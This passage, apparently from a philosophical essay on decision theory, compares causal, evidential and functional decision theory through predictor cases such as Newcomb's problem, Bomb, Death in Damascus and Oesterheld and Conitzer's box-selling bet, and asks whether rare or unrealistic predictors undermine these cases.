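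The starting population mattered too. When CDT agents began as a large majority, FDT agents rarely met each other. FDT agents took over only because the program randomly changed the type of 0.1% of agents in each generation. Without these mutations, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

In another simulation, every agent faced the transparent-box problem, with prizes of 1,000 and 10,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT agents could expect to earn 9,910 a round and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT agents took over quickly. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs. Where one-boxing isn't worthwhile, FDT agents take both boxes and earn the same as CDT agents.

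In that simulation, agents met a predictor in every round. If they met one only once in a thousand rounds, the FDT agents' average advantage would fall from 8,810 a round to 8.81, and extra calculations that reduced their payoff by 10 a round would outweigh it. Topper also left out problems in which FDT agents do worse, such as Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem. If such demons were as common as ordinary predictors and offered the same prizes, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

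Simulations like these can show which agents prosper in a given environment, but not which agents choose rationally, because selection favours anything that brings in utility.

### Doing well and choosing rationally

Schwarz accepts that nearly everyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem leaves with $1,000,000, and still calls their choice irrational. Wells defends this view in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes only that box every month gets far richer than a green-eyed player who takes both, but she is rich because of her eyes, and each month she gives up the $1,000 in the other box. Wells concludes that greater wealth is a sign of better choices only when everyone had the same opportunities. Players in Newcomb's problem don't have the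 same opportunities, because the predictor gives one-boxers a full box and two-boxers an empty one.

An FDT supporter can accept this principle and still disagree about Newcomb's problem. The blue-eyed player would have had blue eyes whatever her decision function returned. But if a predictor has modelled how someone decides, a different decision would have meant a different opportunity. Wells treats everything that an agent's present act can't causally affect as part of her circumstances, so his verdict on Newcomb's problem depends on a causal view of what is up to her.

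Wells also constructs a problem in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying gets her nothing extra. Before she decides, she can look at a light whose setting depends partly on what is in the box and partly on a prediction of whether she will pay. If an EDT agent looked, she would pay the $3,000, because whether the light was on or off, she would treat paying as evidence that the box contained the cheque. She foresees this, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

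An FDT agent would do the same as the CDT agent, since the coin would have landed the same way whatever her function returned. FDT therefore does better than EDT in this case by a test that causal theorists accept, but no better than CDT.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theorists to scientists who test medicines. An experimenter changes one thing, keeps other influences fixed and observes the result. In Newcomb's problem, if she changes the act and holds the forecast fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If she instead changes the agent's decision theory before the predictor examines the agent, agents whose theories recommend taking one box earn far more. Greene prefers the second experiment, because it seems odd for rationality to be a handicap when agents have equal abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck.

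Greene takes this approach from the economist Thomas Schelling, who judged rules by their results. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either, so players who follow it should choose at random and match half the time. Most people say heads and do much better. Nobody predicts anyone in this game, so judging rules by their results doesn't depend on predictors.

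Greene also requires fair problems, in which rewards do not refer essentially to the theory an agent follows, and suspects that no theory does best in all of them. Rarity doesn't matter to this comparison, because Greene wants decision theory to cover all possible worlds, not only the actual one. But for agents with limited time and thinking power, Greene would rank theories by their weighted average success over a given set of problems. If the weights reflect how often each problem occurs, rare predictors will count for little.

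This approach doesn't support all of FDT's advice. Greene starts the experiment when an agent can first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her theory can't have influenced it, and Greene says such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. An FDT agent would still take one box in that case. Parfit would also deny that a theory's success shows that each act it recommends is rational.

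In 2026 one defender of FDT's recommendations proposed giving up that step. Everyone agrees that a person who expects to meet a blackmailer with good foresight would benefit from binding herself to refuse. Under the proposal, she would make a general commitment to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to. If she keeps it, she will act like an FDT agent, even in Bomb, without having to call each act rational or believe that she can change the past. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" would be about when people benefit from making their future selves choose irrationally.

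This proposal makes rarity relevant because making a commitment is an ordinary act with causal effects, and someone who will never meet a predictor gains nothing from it. But she will also never suffer for it in a case like Bomb. Halving the number of predictors halves both the expected gains and losses, so rarity can make the commitment a bad idea only if making or keeping it takes effort. The commitment also comes too late to influence a predictor who has already examined her. The proposal's answer is that hardly any predictor has studied people closely enough for this to matter, which assumes good predictors are rare.

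### Bets that CDT agents lose

Some predictor cases are objections to CDT. In Death in Damascus, a CDT agent keeps changing her mind about whether to flee, and the philosopher James Joyce has proposed that she deliberate until she is indifferent. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, she is indifferent when she thinks there is a 50.05% chance that she will stay and that Death will be in Damascus. Staying then seems worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000, and fleeing seems worth 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Both come to $499,500, although she knows that Death will find her in either city.

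Ahmed added a coin that even Death cannot predict, which the agent can buy for $1. If she uses it to choose where to go, she has a real 50% chance of surviving. The CDT agent won't pay, because her calculation already gives her that chance without the coin. EDT and FDT agents buy it. The coin is worth buying even if Death is fallible, as long as Death is right more than about 50.05% of the time. In defence of CDT, Greene suggests that an indifferent agent has to break the tie somehow, so she is really choosing between a method that Death can foresee and one that Death can't. On this view, a CDT agent would buy the coin too.

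*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that is easier to imagine. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer can take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

A box that the buyer chooses has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average and she loses 25 cents. A CDT agent buys one anyway, for these reasons:

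1. The contents are already fixed, so she uses the chances she gave them before deciding.
2. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box is full.
3. The probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.
4. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50 and costs $1.

Once she has paid, she realises that the box she chose is probably empty.

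In a longer version, the seller comes on Monday and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent knows she would buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents, a certain loss she could have avoided by refusing both offers. EDT and FDT agents refuse both and lose nothing.

The bet answers one version of the complaint about rarity. Someone might think that one-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem but keep following CDT, because she will almost certainly never face the problem and so loses almost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if a CDT agent will voluntarily hand over money, other people have a reason to create the situation in which she does so. The rarity of such situations therefore protects her less.

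The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%, rather than the 75% assumed so far, if she sets the prize just above $2. If she is right 60% of the time, for example, she can put $2.25 in each box instead of $3. The CDT agent still expects at least $1.12 for her dollar, while the seller pays out 90 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think many people are predictable enough for this. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over some 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

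One reply from causal theorists is that a buyer who tosses a coin to choose between the boxes has an even chance of getting $3 and gains 50 cents on average. But under CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than taking the box that seems more likely to hold the money, and a seller who can see the buyer toss a coin could then empty both boxes.

Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* favors a version of CDT on which a choice must still look best when the agent makes it. Buying a box fails this test because the other box looks better once she settles on one. Declining also fails, because if she settles on that, both boxes are probably full. Schwarz thinks she should stay undecided, which earns her a profit if the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end. If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable. He can understand saying that rationality then neither permits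 nor forbids any option, though he finds it intuitive that declining is better than buying.

A causal theorist could also point out that an agent who declines probably leaves behind two full boxes, either of which would have earned her $2. This is the usual causal reply to one-boxers, and it is reasonable if one accepts it in Newcomb's problem. But the CDT agent pays nothing in Newcomb's problem, and here she pays for a box that she will expect to be empty.

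FDT agents can also be exploited. A swindler could tell the story of the counterfactual mugging, claim that the coin landed tails and ask for $100. Suppose an honest person telling this story would predict perfectly and swindlers always say tails. An FDT agent should pay if she thinks the story has more than about a 2% chance of being true, and a swindler can lower that threshold by promising a larger prize. If real predictors are rare and she knows it, she will be safe.

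### Dismissing Newcomb's problem but keeping Bomb

Critics who dismiss Newcomb's problem as unrealistic cannot easily rely on Bomb, which also involves a predictor. The table shows how accurate the predictor must be for each case to pose a problem for the theory it targets.

| Case | Theory it targets | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, usual prizes | CDT | 50.05% |
| Death in Damascus with the $1 coin | CDT | about 50.05% |
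| Two boxes for sale, $3 prize | CDT | 66.7% |
| Bomb, counting death as a $10 million loss | FDT | 99.999% |
| Bomb with a $1,000 fine instead | FDT | 90.9% |
| Waking only those who will cut off a leg, if losing it is a third as bad as never waking | FDT | 60% |

Somebody who rejects only cases that need a nearly infallible predictor has to give up the original version of Bomb and can keep all the cases against CDT. But she also has to keep the fine and the leg, which test the same feature of FDT as Bomb. If she rejects every case that nobody has faced, she loses all the cases in the table.

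A critic can consistently treat Newcomb's problem and Bomb differently, because how often a problem occurs affects a theory's practical benefits but not whether the problem is a counterexample. She can say that Newcomb's problem gives people no practical reason to adopt FDT, since they will never face it, and that Bomb shows FDT is false as a universal standard, since one possible counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. But she must then let FDT's supporters use Newcomb's problem as a possible counterexample to CDT. She can reject their verdict about it, as Schwarz does, but not on the ground that predictors are rare.

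To be equally consistent, FDT's supporters can't dismiss Bomb because its predictor is implausibly accurate and then support their theory with Death in Damascus, which has a similar predictor. They can say that a real person who saw the bomb should doubt the story and pay the $100, but that is a different problem from the one MacAskill described, in which FDT still recommends taking the box with the bomb.

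### What unrealistic cases can show

A case can separate CDT from FDT only if something besides the agent's act depends on her decision function, and a predictor is a simple way to meet that condition. Greene thinks imaginary cases serve the same purpose as laboratory experiments, since both change one factor while holding the others fixed. For example, the agent in Bomb is the last person in the universe, which rules out any concern for her reputation.

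Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a defender of causal decision theory (CDT) objecting that judging the theory by cases with predictors is like judging a car by how it performs underwater. They reply that even if such cases are outside CDT's scope, people will still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents. Most of CDT's defenders also already apply it to a case with a predictor, since they say that taking both boxes is the correct answer to Newcomb's problem. The car comparison would be fair if they offered CDT only for situations without predictors.

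A better objection to unrealistic cases is that intuitions about them may be unreliable. People learned to judge threats and bargains in a world where strangers who claim to see the future are usually lying, and where giving in to one blackmailer encourages the next. A thought experiment can stipulate that neither is true, but readers may still respond as if they were. An error rate of one in a trillion trillion is also much harder to imagine than burning to death. Many people give conflicting verdicts on the transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker, which suggests that their responses are unstable.

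One remedy is to change the unrealistic details and see whether the verdict changes. Someone who would take one box if the predictor were 99% accurate but both if it were 60% accurate is responding to something that none of the three theories includes in its calculations. Someone who would refuse to burn but would accept the $1,000 fine may have been responding to the fire rather than to the principle that a person should never knowingly take the worse of two certain outcomes. Those who give the same answer in both versions have better evidence for their view.
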